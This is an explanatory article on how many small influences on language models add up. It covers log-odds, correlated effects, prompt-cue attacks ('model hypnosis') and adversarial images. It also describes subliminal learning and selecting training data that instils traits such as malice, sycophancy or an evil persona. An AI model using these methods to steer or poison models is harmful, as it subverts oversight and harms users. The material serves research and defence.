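# When it is safe to ignore many individually negligible influences on AI behavior

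## What it means to call an influence on a model negligible

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns its behavior in training rather than following a list of written rules. That behavior depends on many things, including the documents in the training data, the ratings people gave to earlier answers, the settings of the training run and the exact wording of each request. An influence on a model is anything that would alter what the model does if it were changed, such as a single training example, one term in a reward, one internal feature or one word in a prompt. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, traced an odd verbal habit of its models to one of the many small incentives that shape their behavior in *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

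Most influences on a model are tiny, and developers and researchers ignore nearly all of them, largely because they have no alternative. An influence is individually negligible when removing it alone would change the model's behavior by less than anyone would notice or measure. Even if ten thousand influences each meet this definition, separate evidence is needed to show that they are negligible together.

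### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of connected simple units. Each connection has an adjustable strength called a weight. The network takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers feed the network text while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, puts the quantity of text at "billions or trillions of examples". Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

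Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company trains ChatGPT's models by fine-tuning a base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then applying reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model answers a prompt and several reward signals rate the answer on such things as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like it. An update then makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. OpenAI often tests many minor adjustments to this process separately, then combines them into one updated model and evaluates that, so judging small influences one at a time is ordinary practice.

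One common reward signal comes from human preferences. People cannot rate every answer a model gives during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to rate answers in their place. Human raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that developers often start with a pretrained language model and replace its final output layer with a part that produces a single number, the score. They train the reward model on the raters' choices to give the preferred response the higher score, then use its scores to help train the language model.

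Developers can also turn a model into an AI agent by connecting it to tools and to software that lets it plan and act over many steps. An agent fixing a bug might read some files, edit one, run the tests, read the error message and edit again. The full sequence of steps in one run is called a trajectory. Each step's output typically becomes part of the next step's input, so an early mistake can remain in the model's input for the rest of the run.

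### Measuring a small shift

Percentages are an awkward unit for small influences, because the same push moves a 50% answer much further than a 99% answer. Log-odds avoid the problem. The log-odds of an answer are the (natural) logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of its alternative:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An answer with a probability of 50% has log-odds of 0. Adding 0.1 to the log-odds raises the probability to about 52.5%, a change nobody would notice in ordinary use. Adding 5 raises it to about 99.3%. The change in probability also depends heavily on the starting point. Adding 5 multiplies the odds by about 148, so a behavior that starts at one in a million rises to roughly 148 in a million, which is still rare.

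Log-odds are also useful because many small effects add on this scale, whereas they combine awkwardly as percentages. At its last step, a network computes a score for each candidate token by adding up contributions from many internal parts, and the log-odds between two candidates are the difference between their scores. Reward models usually work the same way, because developers commonly fit them with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons in which the difference between two responses' scores is the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. A score difference of 0.1 means a predicted preference of 52.5% to 47.5%.

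### Three arguments for ignoring an influence

People usually justify ignoring an influence by saying that it makes up a tiny share of the training data, has a tiny weight in the model's computation, or is very unlikely ever to occur. They have to ignore some influences because nobody can inspect them all.

The direct way to measure the influence of one document among billions is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the document, training the model again and comparing the results. As Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence*, doing this for every training example takes one retraining per example, which is infeasible for a large model. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on tracing model behavior back to training data, reports a test with only 1,024 training sequences. The experimenters removed 50 of them, one at a time, and repeated this with 50 random seeds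 because chance elements of training also change the outcome. Each seed took one run on the full data plus 50 runs with a sequence missing, so measuring about a twentieth of even this small dataset took 2,550 training runs.

The effects that researchers can measure are mostly very small. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) found that randomness in a model's starting weights and in the make-up of its training batches often outweighs the influence of an individual example. Only rarely did one example consistently affect a particular prediction. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimated how much one extra copy of a training sequence would raise the log-probability of a given answer. For a model with 52 billion parameters, estimates above 0.1 were rare, and for the eight answers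 shown, none of the more than five million sequences scanned had an estimate above 1. An increase of 0.1 makes an answer about 10% more likely, so a probability of 1% becomes 1.1%.

The argument from a tiny share therefore works well for the typical document but is weaker as a general rule, because a document's share of the influence can differ from its share of the data. In the same work, on a model with 22 billion parameters, the most influential 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question.

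One reason to call an influence negligible is that it has a tiny weight in the model's internal arithmetic. Each unit in a network adds together inputs from many others, so a connection whose weight is close to zero usually passes on almost nothing. Likewise, a stray word in a long prompt usually contributes little if the attention mechanism, which determines how much each part of the input counts, gives it almost no weight. Engineers rely on small changes having little effect when they store a model's weights at reduced precision to save memory. The rounding changes nearly every weight slightly, and if it is moderate, the model behaves much as before. This is better evidence that small influences can be ignored together than deleting any number of connections one at a time, because it covers all the weights at once. But rounding errors aren't chosen to change the model's behavior in a particular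 way. Fine-tuning can also change each weight only slightly, but the training algorithm chooses the direction of each change, and the combined changes can turn a base model into an assistant.

An influence that is very unlikely to occur is different, because its effect may be large when it does. A model might have a behavior that appears only in response to a trigger, an input pattern that no ordinary user will ever type. The case for ignoring it rests on expected harm, which is the probability of the behavior multiplied by the damage it would do. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) grants that a person may be right to ignore a one-in-a-million risk when only one life is at stake. The difficulty of testing is another reason to ignore rare behaviors. If a model does something once in a million answers, a tester who reads 10,000 of them has about a 1% chance of seeing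 it, and could spend those hours on faults that users meet every day.

### From each to all

Even if each influence in a large collection is safe to ignore, the collection as a whole may not be. Showing that no single removal makes a noticeable difference doesn't show what removing everything at once would do. For example, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* found that no single sequence did much to produce the answers under study, and concluded from this that the models had learned them from the collective contributions of many examples.

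*VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) describes a language model with one billion parameters that Google trained under differential privacy, a method that adds random noise during training to limit how much any one sequence of 1,024 tokens can affect the model. If a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model essentially does not know it, because its answers are statistically similar to those of a model that never trained on that sequence. If many sequences contain the fact, the model can generally supply it. The limit is looser for larger groups of sequences, and for *k* sequences the main term of the standard bound is *k* times as large on a logarithmic scale. An auditor could therefore correctly show, for each training sequence, that the model hardly depends on it, although the model learned what it knows from those same sequences.

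Fifty influences that each raise the log-odds of a behavior by 0.1 raise them by 5 in total, enough to take its probability from 50% to 99.3%. If the influences push in random directions instead, they largely cancel.

Adding up the individual effects gives their combined effect only if they are independent. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) makes this objection to the textbook method, which scores a group of training examples as the sum of its members' scores. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, analyze a simple case where the sum fails completely. The training data fall into groups of interchangeable examples, and the model needs at least one example from each group. As long as every group has two or more members, removing any single example doesn't change the model's error, so every example has a leave-one-out influence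 of exactly zero. But removing a whole group raises the error by a fixed amount, even though its members' influences sum to zero.

The interaction can also be partial. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, work it out for the slope of a fitted line. If an analyst deletes a set *S* of data points, the slope falls by

$$\frac{\sum_{s \in S} x_s r_s}{\sum_{t \notin S} x_t^2}$$

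where *x* is a point's horizontal position, after adjustment for other variables, and *r* is its vertical distance from the original line. The numerator is an ordinary sum over the deleted points. The denominator covers the points that remain, and it shrinks with each deletion, which amplifies whatever is on top. In one of their examples, with five points, the most influential single point does not even belong to the most influential set of three. Trying every combination is no way out in general: at a microsecond per set, checking all the sets of 10 among 100 points would take about 200 days, and sets of 11 about four and a half years.

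Parfit found the same mistake in moral reasoning. A thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, and the water will be shared equally among a thousand wounded men in the desert. Once a hundred people have poured in their pints, one more gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he cannot notice. If the other nine hundred keep their water for that reason, each man drinks a tenth of a pint instead of a whole one. Parfit thinks we can usually ignore a small chance, but not when it may affect a very large number of people or will be taken a very large number of times. His example is a one-in-a-million daily risk of catastrophe from each of many components in many nuclear reactors. In a later draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), Parfit kept his verdict on the water case but explained it by the small real effect of each pint instead of by what the group does together.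 He also distinguishes it from a case where the cart is already full and one more pint does nothing, which is close to Bai and Zhi's case of interchangeable examples.

Influences on an AI model that are negligible individually can still matter together, for four reasons. Small effects can add up when many of them push behavior in the same direction. Optimization can amplify a small bias in a reward. For example, if a reward model scores agreement slightly higher, training on that reward can produce sycophancy, a tendency to endorse what the user believes or wants to hear even when it is wrong. Errors can compound over the steps of a trajectory because an agent works from its own earlier output. Finally, a behavior that almost never occurs in a single conversation can occur every day once a model has enough conversations.

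## When small effects cancel and when they add up

How far a collection of small effects moves a model depends on how many there are, how large each one is and how often they push in the same direction. The arithmetic is simplest when they all have the same size. Suppose *n* influences each shift the log-odds of some behavior by *s*, either up or down, and write ε for the direction of each one, +1 or −1. The total shift is

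$$S = s\,(\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_n)$$

If every effect has the same direction, the effects are aligned and their total, *S*, is *sn*. If a separate coin toss decides each direction, *S* averages zero, but any one set of tosses usually leaves a surplus of ups or downs. The standard deviation is the usual measure of that surplus, and here it equals the square root of the average of *S*².

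*S*² equals *s*² times the sum of the products of each direction with every direction, including itself. The *n* products of a direction with itself are always 1. The other *n*(*n* − 1) products are of two different directions, and if the directions are independent coin tosses, these are +1 as often as −1 and average zero. The average of *S*² is therefore *ns*², and the typical shift is its square root, *s*√*n*.

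Real influences often fall somewhere between coin tosses and full agreement. Let ρ be the correlation between two directions, which in this setting is just the average value of their product. Each of the *n*(*n* − 1) cross terms then contributes ρ instead of zero, and the variance (the square of the standard deviation) becomes

$$\text{Var}(S) = ns^2\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

Setting ρ to 0 gives the square-root law again, and setting it to 1 gives *n*²*s*², whose square root is *sn*. For effects of 0.001 log-odds each, the typical shifts are:

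| Number of effects | Independent directions | Correlation of 1% | Full alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |

With 10,000 effects whose directions are independent, a typical upward shift raises an answer's probability from 50% to about 52.5%. If the directions have a correlation of 1%, the probability rises to about 73%, and if all the effects push upward, it rises to 99.995%.

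Two effects with a correlation of 1% push in the same direction 50.5% of the time instead of 50%, which is hard to detect. A common cause can produce this correlation by splitting the effects 55 to 45, in a direction nobody knows beforehand. If 5,500 effects of 0.001 push up and 4,500 push down, the surplus of 1,000 produces a net shift of 1.0. For *n* effects with correlation ρ, the correlation starts to matter when (*n* − 1)ρ gets near 1, which for 10,000 effects means a correlation of about 0.0001. Well beyond that point, the typical shift is close to *sn*√ρ, where *s* is the size of each effect, so it grows in proportion to *n*, as it does when all the effects push the same way.

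An analyst who wrongly assumes that effects are independent can also underestimate their combined shift by much more than they can overestimate it. The average correlation among *n* effects can't fall below −1/(*n* − 1), because a variance can't be negative. In the 10,000-effect example, the analyst expects a shift of about 0.1, but the true typical shift could be as low as zero or as high as 10.

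Measuring the total effect is a much easier way to detect correlation among the influences than checking them pair by pair, because it takes tens of thousands of observations of a single pair to tell a correlation of 0.01 from zero. If the total varies across prompts or training runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, where independence predicts 0.1, the variance is nine times the predicted value and the average correlation must be about 0.0008.

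### A guarantee that rests on independence

The square-root law describes a typical shift. McDiarmid's inequality limits the unlikely ones, and it comes about as close as mathematics does to proving that individually negligible influences are negligible together. Suppose a quantity *f* depends on *n* inputs, and changing input *i* alone can never change *f* by more than δᵢ, whatever the other inputs are. If the inputs are independent random variables, then, in the form that *Gaussian concentration, integral probability metrics, and coupling functionals for infinite lattice systems* (2026) gives, the chance that *f* exceeds its average by *u* or more is at most

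$$\exp\left(-\frac{2u^2}{\sum_i \delta_i^2}\right)$$

In the running example, reversing one direction changes the total by 0.002, so the sum in the denominator is 0.04. The chance of an upward shift of 0.5 or more is then at most about four in a million, and the chance of a shift of 1 or more is below one in 10²¹. The result also applies to many functions other than sums, because the inputs can interact in any way that respects the limits δᵢ. The inputs don't need to follow the same distribution either, as *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) points out.

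The guarantee holds only if the effects are independent. Otherwise, the limits on individual effects imply only that the total stays between −10 and 10. Suppose a common cause gives each of the 10,000 effects a 55% chance of going in one shared direction, which is equally likely to be up or down. The total then reaches 1 or more about a quarter of the time, even though no individual effect has grown.

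The inequality limits how far the total departs from its average, but that average may itself be far from zero. If each effect independently has a 55% chance of pushing the total up, the total will very reliably be close to 1. The limit on each input must also hold for every setting of the others, whereas a leave-one-out test checks only one setting. Bai and Zhi's interchangeable training examples can therefore all pass such a test and still matter as a group.

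### Presuming that unknown correlations are zero

Nobody can measure the correlations among all the small influences on a large model, so anyone who ignores those influences has to assume something about how they correlate. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) makes a principled case for assuming zero correlation. If someone can estimate the averages of *X* and *Y* but doesn't know how the two relate, they should estimate the average of *XY* by multiplying the two averages. For two directions that each average zero, the product is zero, which removes the cross terms from the variance. The paper argues that there is no more reason to guess a positive correlation than a negative one, and that a reasonable guess open to revision is better than no answer.

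The main example comes from number theory. About one in ln *N* of the whole numbers up to *N* are prime. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" are treated as independent, the estimated number of pairs of primes *x* and *x* + 2 up to *N* is *N*/(ln *N*)². The two events are connected in some ways. For example, if *x* is an odd prime, *x* + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. But all the known corrections together raise the estimate by only about 30%.

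The same reasoning fails for *x* and *x* + 1. It gives the same estimate, and a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many pairs of primes. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the method's probabilities account for bad luck but not for the possibility that somebody has missed a correlation.

A small logic circuit in the same paper is a closer analogy to a neural network. Assuming independence at every gate gives an estimated chance of 30/64, or about 47%, that the circuit outputs 1. The true chance is 25%. The estimate is too high because two of the gates share an input, as units in a neural network do almost everywhere.

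An analyst who knows of a common cause can account for it and then presume that whatever remains is independent. Christiano and colleagues take this approach from the mathematician Terence Tao. In the 55–45 example, the analyst would first estimate the lean, which contributes 1.0, and then apply the square-root law to the leftover variation, which contributes about 0.1.

Errors from selectively revealed evidence are harder to correct. If a sum of *n* terms has a standard deviation of *d*, someone who chooses which terms to reveal can mislead an observer by an amount on the order of *d*√*n*. For example, if 10,000 effects each have size 0.001 and half of them push upward, revealing only that half suggests a shift of 5 when the real total is close to zero. Christiano and colleagues therefore defend the resulting estimates as reasonable beliefs only when nobody has cherry-picked the evidence.

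They also knew of no formal procedure that met all their conditions for this kind of reasoning. Later work from the same organization, the Alignment Research Center, made a procedure of this kind work on one class of neural networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. Their method tracks the averages and correlations of the network's units from layer to layer. It also tracks more complicated relationships up to a chosen order and neglects most higher-order ones. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat the usual method, averaging over sampled inputs, with amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

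So neglecting unknown correlations can work very well inside a neural network. But Wu and colleagues drew every weight independently at random, whereas training adjusts all the weights toward the same objective. That gives us reason to expect correlations before looking for any. The presumption of independence is meant for cases where we know nothing about how two things relate, so it no longer applies once we know that a network has been trained.

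### Model hypnosis

An experiment on language models produced both the cancelling case and the aligned case from the same ingredients. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, wrote prompts in which an irrelevant passage comes before a question with two permitted answers. Each passage has slots, and each slot has a fixed menu of options. They used four kinds of passage:

- a list of ten animals, drawn from a pool of 200
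- a 20-sentence story about a walk, with ten paraphrases of each sentence
- the same story with each sentence either clean or containing one of five small errors, such as a misspelling or a missing full stop
- a block of technical data with 12 fields and six possible values for each

The three questions were whether the model prefers the number 5 or 7, whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater harms, and whether the model is conscious. Combining them with four kinds of passage gives 12 settings.

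They tested 16 models that answered immediately, without reasoning first. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Phi and OLMo families, and the largest had 72 billion parameters. For each model and setting, Boix-Adsera and Tessler filled the slots at random 12,000 times and read the log-odds of the two answers directly from the model's scores. They then fitted an additive formula,

$$\hat{\ell}(s) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} \beta_i(s_i)$$

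where β₀ is a baseline, *L* is the number of slots and βᵢ(*s*ᵢ) is the estimated effect of putting option *s*ᵢ in slot *i*. The formula has no room for interactions between slots. Even so, on prompts left out of the fitting it explained a median of about 75% of the variation in log-odds (an *R*² of 0.75). The middle 90% of cases ran from 0.54 to 0.93, with typos fitting worse than average and technical data better.

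In a separate test, Boix-Adsera and Tessler measured the interactions directly. They gave each of ten slots two possible animals and tried all 1,024 resulting lists, repeating this with 16 sets of animals. On Qwen2.5-7B, the animals' separate effects accounted for 87.3% of the variance on average, and adding pairwise interactions raised this to 96.8%.

In a random prompt, some options push toward one answer and some toward the other, so their effects tend to cancel and the log-odds usually stay within a fairly narrow band. To find prompts whose options mostly push the same way, Boix-Adsera and Tessler used the fitted formula to pick the 100 prompts with the highest predicted log-odds and the 100 with the lowest, tried them on the model, and kept the most extreme prompt in each direction. The gap between those two prompts averaged about ten times the standard deviation among random prompts.

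Under the two laws, we would expect a factor of roughly ten. Suppose the effects of the ten paraphrases in each slot of the paraphrased story are drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best and worst of ten draws are about 3σ apart on average, so over 20 slots the two selected prompts differ by about 60σ. Random prompts have a standard deviation of σ√20, or about 4.5σ. The ratio is around 14, and imperfect additivity should lower it somewhat.

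Random testing can miss these extremes. If the selected prompts lie about five standard deviations above and below the average, a random prompt would get that far in a given direction only about once in 3.5 million tries (again assuming a bell curve). A tester could find nothing alarming in all 12,000 random results, even though those results contain the data needed to construct an alarming prompt.

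In the most striking example, Qwen3-8B was given a six-sentence version of the story. With the original wording, the probability that it answered "yes" to the question about causing harm was 6%. One set of paraphrases raised this to 99.93%, and another lowered it to 0.000024%. In another example, a list that included wasps, rats, vipers and hornets made Qwen2.5-32B almost certain to agree that causing the harm is right, while one with penguins, guinea pigs and red pandas made it almost certain to disagree.

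One or two powerful options could have produced results like these on their own, so Boix-Adsera and Tessler calculated an effective number of contributing slots. If *g*ᵢ is the part of the predicted gap that comes from slot *i*, this number is

$$L_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i g_i\right)^2}{\sum_i g_i^2}$$

This measure equals the total number of slots when all of them contribute equally, and 1 when only one contributes. It was 9.3 out of 10 for the wasps and penguins. For the longer stories, it was 17.6 out of 20 in a paraphrase example and 16.9 out of 20 in a typo example. Technical data was the exception, at 4.0 out of 12 in one case where the question was about 5 and 7, and a field that could read "priority: 5" accounted for much of the gap.

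These cues are inconspicuous to a reader, but many of them aren't individually negligible in the strict sense. Changing the six-sentence story from its original wording to the "yes" wording moved the log-odds by about 10, or roughly 1.7 per sentence. A change of 1.7 raises an answer's probability from 50% to about 84%, which anyone measuring it would notice. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that ten or twenty weak effects add up and can be made to push in the same direction. Extending this conclusion to thousands of much smaller effects relies on the formula, although the same additivity also appears in training data.

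The choice of animals suggests why cues might favor the same answer even without an attacker. Animals that people tend to dislike pushed Qwen2.5-32B toward accepting harm, and lists with chimpanzees, whales and dolphins pushed several models toward saying they are conscious. Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest, without having tested it, that each cue may have a weak but real association with one of the answers. If so, an ordinary article about household pests would contain many cues favoring the same answer simply because of its subject. The subject would be a common cause of the cues, so ρ in the variance formula would be above zero.

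### Reasoning models and transfer

Models that reason before answering are harder to study this way, because the answer depends on the reasoning the model happens to write and nobody can read its log-odds off directly. Boix-Adsera and Tessler instead collected one answer for each random prompt and fitted the additive formula to those. With commercial models they concentrated on settings where the answer wasn't already close to certain. They estimated each final probability from 100 new answers that had played no part in choosing the prompt:

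| Model | Irrelevant passage | Answer | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Animals | "Yes" to being conscious | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Animals | Prefers 5 to 7 | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 terra | Typos | "Yes" to causing one harm to prevent five | 31% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | Themes of an essay collection | Disagrees with causing the harm | 8% | 76% |

Reasoning therefore doesn't reliably remove the cues' influence. But these are a few selected cases, so they show that such prompts exist for these models but not how common they are.

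Prompts built for one model also tended to work on others. Boix-Adsera and Tessler took pairs of extreme prompts from one model and tried them on another. Among the 16 models that answered immediately, most pairs kept the direction of their effect, especially within the same model family. Animal lists transferred significantly better than chance, as did some of the paraphrases and technical data. An attacker could therefore find cues on a freely available model and use them on a different one. Transfer also weakens the defense of asking several models and averaging their answers, because averaging removes effects that vary independently between models but preserves the part they share.

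### The earlier version in images

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a simple classifier to explain why image classifiers can mislabel a picture with high confidence after changes too faint for a person to see. The simple classifier multiplies each of *n* input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average size of *m*, and an attacker changes every value by a tiny amount *e* in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by *emn*. The combined effect grows with *n*, even though each change stays just as faint. Changes of the same size in random directions have an expected effect of zero.

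Real classifiers are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the attack to work. They calculated which way to nudge each pixel of an image and changed the label that GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, gave it. Each nudge was the size of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Nudges of a quarter of the range from black to white made another neural network misread 89.4% of the handwritten digits it was tested on.

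*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that when the boundary between two labels is nearly flat, altering the label with random noise takes a change about √*d* times as large as the best-chosen one. Here *d* is the number of input values. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so the factor is nearly 390.

Researchers have disputed whether linearity fully explains why these classifiers are so vulnerable. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted at the time but offered a rival account. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks were more non-linear in the directions attackers use than in random directions, which contradicts the assumption of exact linearity around an image. Whatever the explanation, the attacks show that chosen changes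 affect the classifiers more than random ones do.

Goodfellow and colleagues also found that training a model on random changes barely protects it against deliberately chosen ones. Training the digit classifier on deliberately chosen changes cut its error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training it on images with random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Random noise mostly cancels, so it rarely produces difficult examples for the model to learn from.

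### Limits and defenses

*Model Hypnosis* used only questions with two permitted answers, and its results may not carry over directly to long replies or to an agent's actions. A large shift in log-odds may also leave the answer unchanged if the model was already close to certain. The additive formula becomes less accurate on prompts unlike those used to fit it. When Boix-Adsera and Tessler allowed the same animal to appear several times in a list, they could sometimes push the answer further, but the formula's predictions were generally worse.

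Proposed defenses include putting inputs into a standard form, paraphrasing them at random, averaging a model's answers over several equivalent wordings, and training models to ignore irrelevant details. A filter that looks for forbidden words or explicit instructions is unlikely to help, because no single cue looks suspicious. Signals spread this thinly are also a problem for interpretability methods that search for a few important words or features.

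Their preliminary evidence on paraphrasing is discouraging. They wrote 15 new versions of the text around a list of animals and measured the same 1,000 lists under each version. Rewording changed the baseline considerably but barely changed the effects of the animals. The slope relating the animals' combined score to the log-odds stayed between 0.44 and 0.46 on a Qwen model and between 0.44 and 0.48 on a Llama model.

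That experiment paraphrased the text around the cues but left the cues unchanged. Rewording the cues should work better when they consist of word choices or typos, because it replaces the chosen options with arbitrary ones, so their total effect should fall back toward the square-root law. It would do little against a list of animals, since any faithful paraphrase has to keep the animals.

### When ignoring small effects together is justified

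A group of small influences is safest to ignore when it would be harmless even if every effect pushed in the same direction. This only requires the number of influences multiplied by the size of each to be smaller than any change that matters, so the directions don't need to be known. A hundred effects of 0.001 log-odds add up to at most 0.1, which is easily small enough to ignore, but 10,000 of them could add up to 10.

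A larger group is safe to ignore if *s*√*n* is small and there is good reason to think the square-root law applies. The effects must not favor one direction overall, and their average correlation must be well below 1/*n*. Each effect must also stay small regardless of the other influences. The best check is to measure the group's total effect across many random cases. If nobody can measure it, independence is a reasonable first guess as long as no common cause is apparent and a mistake would be tolerable.

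None of this applies once a person or a training process has selected the influences for their effect. The figure to plan for is then *sn*, even if every random test has found no problem.

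## Weak signals spread across training data

Training examples can share a slight lean toward some behavior even when none of them is about that behavior. The clearest demonstration is subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through training data that appears unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025, using lists of numbers. This matters in practice because developers often train a cheaper model on the output of a stronger one, a process called distillation.

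### A preference carried by numbers

The experiment needs a teacher model and a student model, usually two copies of the same model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original procedure:

1. They gave the teacher a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) telling it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
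2. They asked the teacher to continue short lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tuned the student on 10,000 of the remaining questions and answers, without the system prompt.
5. They asked the student about its favorite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the filter in the original number experiments removed between 23% and 38% of the data. The lists that pass the filter mention no animals, but they can still change the student. When Nief and colleagues used a teacher that loved wolves, the share of the student's answers that named a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in the best setting with the model's default system prompt. Cats, eagles and owls also transferred, but dolphins did not. Cloud and colleagues also got the effect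 with code and written-out reasoning. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge's scores can carry a trait too, even though the student then trains only on its own outputs.

Reading the numbers doesn't reveal the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues tried several ways of finding it, including asking other language models to judge the data, and all failed. Shuffling the numbers within each answer removed the effect, so it depends on their order as well as on which numbers appear.

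*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines how unrelated outputs can teach a student, using an experiment by Cloud and colleagues on a much smaller network. The network has ten outputs for recognizing handwritten digits and some extra outputs with no purpose. The teacher learns to recognize digits. The student has the same starting weights as the teacher and learns only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It never sees a digit or a label, yet it recognizes digits far better than chance. Both sets of outputs depend on the same internal layers, so copying the extra outputs pulls those layers toward the teacher's. In the simplest case, where each network takes one small training step, Li and colleagues prove that the student's change cannot point away from the correct answer. The proof requires the two networks to have the same starting weights.

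### Training examples as vectors

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a more general account. They suppose that every system prompt *s* corresponds to a vector φ(*s*), and every pair of a prompt *p* and a response *r* to a vector ψ(*p*, *r*), such that

$$\log \Pr[r \mid p, s] \approx \langle \phi(s), \psi(p, r) \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors component by component and adds the results. It is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction. The formula is an approximation that is more accurate for longer vectors, and Aden-Ali and colleagues have in mind a length of around 10,000.

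A behavior then has a direction of its own. If *s* is an instruction to love owls and ∅ is an empty system prompt, the direction is *v* = φ(*s*) − φ(∅), and

$$\log \Pr[r \mid p, s] - \log \Pr[r \mid p] \approx \langle v, \psi(p, r) \rangle$$

An example's inner product with *v* measures how much the owl instruction would raise the log-probability of the example's response. Most examples have nothing to do with owls, and their inner products are slightly positive or slightly negative.

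Syla and Li (2026), in notes on a lecture by one of the paper's authors, apply this to fine-tuning. Training on *n* examples without a system prompt raises their total log-probability, which is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \Pr[r_i \mid p_i] \approx \Big\langle \phi(\varnothing), \sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi(p_i, r_i) \Big\rangle$$

The notes assume that training mostly moves φ(∅), the model's default position, and leaves the example vectors where they are. The model then moves in a direction set by the sum of those vectors. If the sum has a positive inner product with *v*, the model moves toward the owl instruction and starts to behave as though it had received that instruction. This can happen even if each example's inner product with *v* is small.

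The teacher's number lists automatically meet this condition because the teacher wrote them under the owl instruction, so on average they are more probable with the instruction than without it. The average difference in log-probability is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if the instruction has no effect on the numbers. The lists therefore lean slightly toward *v*, and over many lists this lean outgrows chance variation, as aligned effects do.

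The account also assumes that different models have roughly the same example vectors. If so, a dataset's effect should carry over from one model to another. This prediction fits datasets of ordinary text better than datasets of number lists.

### Selecting examples that lean the same way

If ordinary examples lean slightly toward or away from every behavior, a person could build a dataset for a chosen behavior just by picking the examples that lean toward it. Aden-Ali and colleagues call this logit-linear selection. They start from a preference dataset, in which each entry has a prompt *p*, a preferred response *r*⁺ and a rejected response *r*⁻. A model scores every entry using a system prompt *s* that describes the behavior:

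$$\Delta = \big(\log \Pr[r^+ \mid p, s] - \log \Pr[r^- \mid p, s]\big) - \big(\log \Pr[r^+ \mid p] - \log \Pr[r^- \mid p]\big)$$

The score measures how much the system prompt strengthens the model's preference for *r*⁺ over *r*⁻. The experimenters remove entries directly related to the behavior, keep the highest-scoring fraction and fine-tune a student on it without the system prompt. The method can also score ordinary fine-tuning data, but those datasets tend to be less diverse, and their examples often share another direction that interferes.

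Student models trained on the selected entries came to prefer a chosen animal, answered in Spanish although the data contained no Spanish, or took on the persona of an evil ruler. The effects also appeared in students from different model families.

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) repeated the method with sycophancy and with malice toward humans. They used a one-billion-parameter model to select 25,000 of the 740,000 pairs in Tulu 2.5, a public dataset. They then trained five students, four of them unrelated to the selecting model, on these pairs and found more of the chosen trait than after training on random pairs.

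Selection this strict greatly increases the sum. If the scores follow a bell curve centered on zero, the top 25,000 of 740,000 pairs average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. Their total is then about 350 times the typical total of 25,000 random pairs, even though each selected pair is only moderately unusual.

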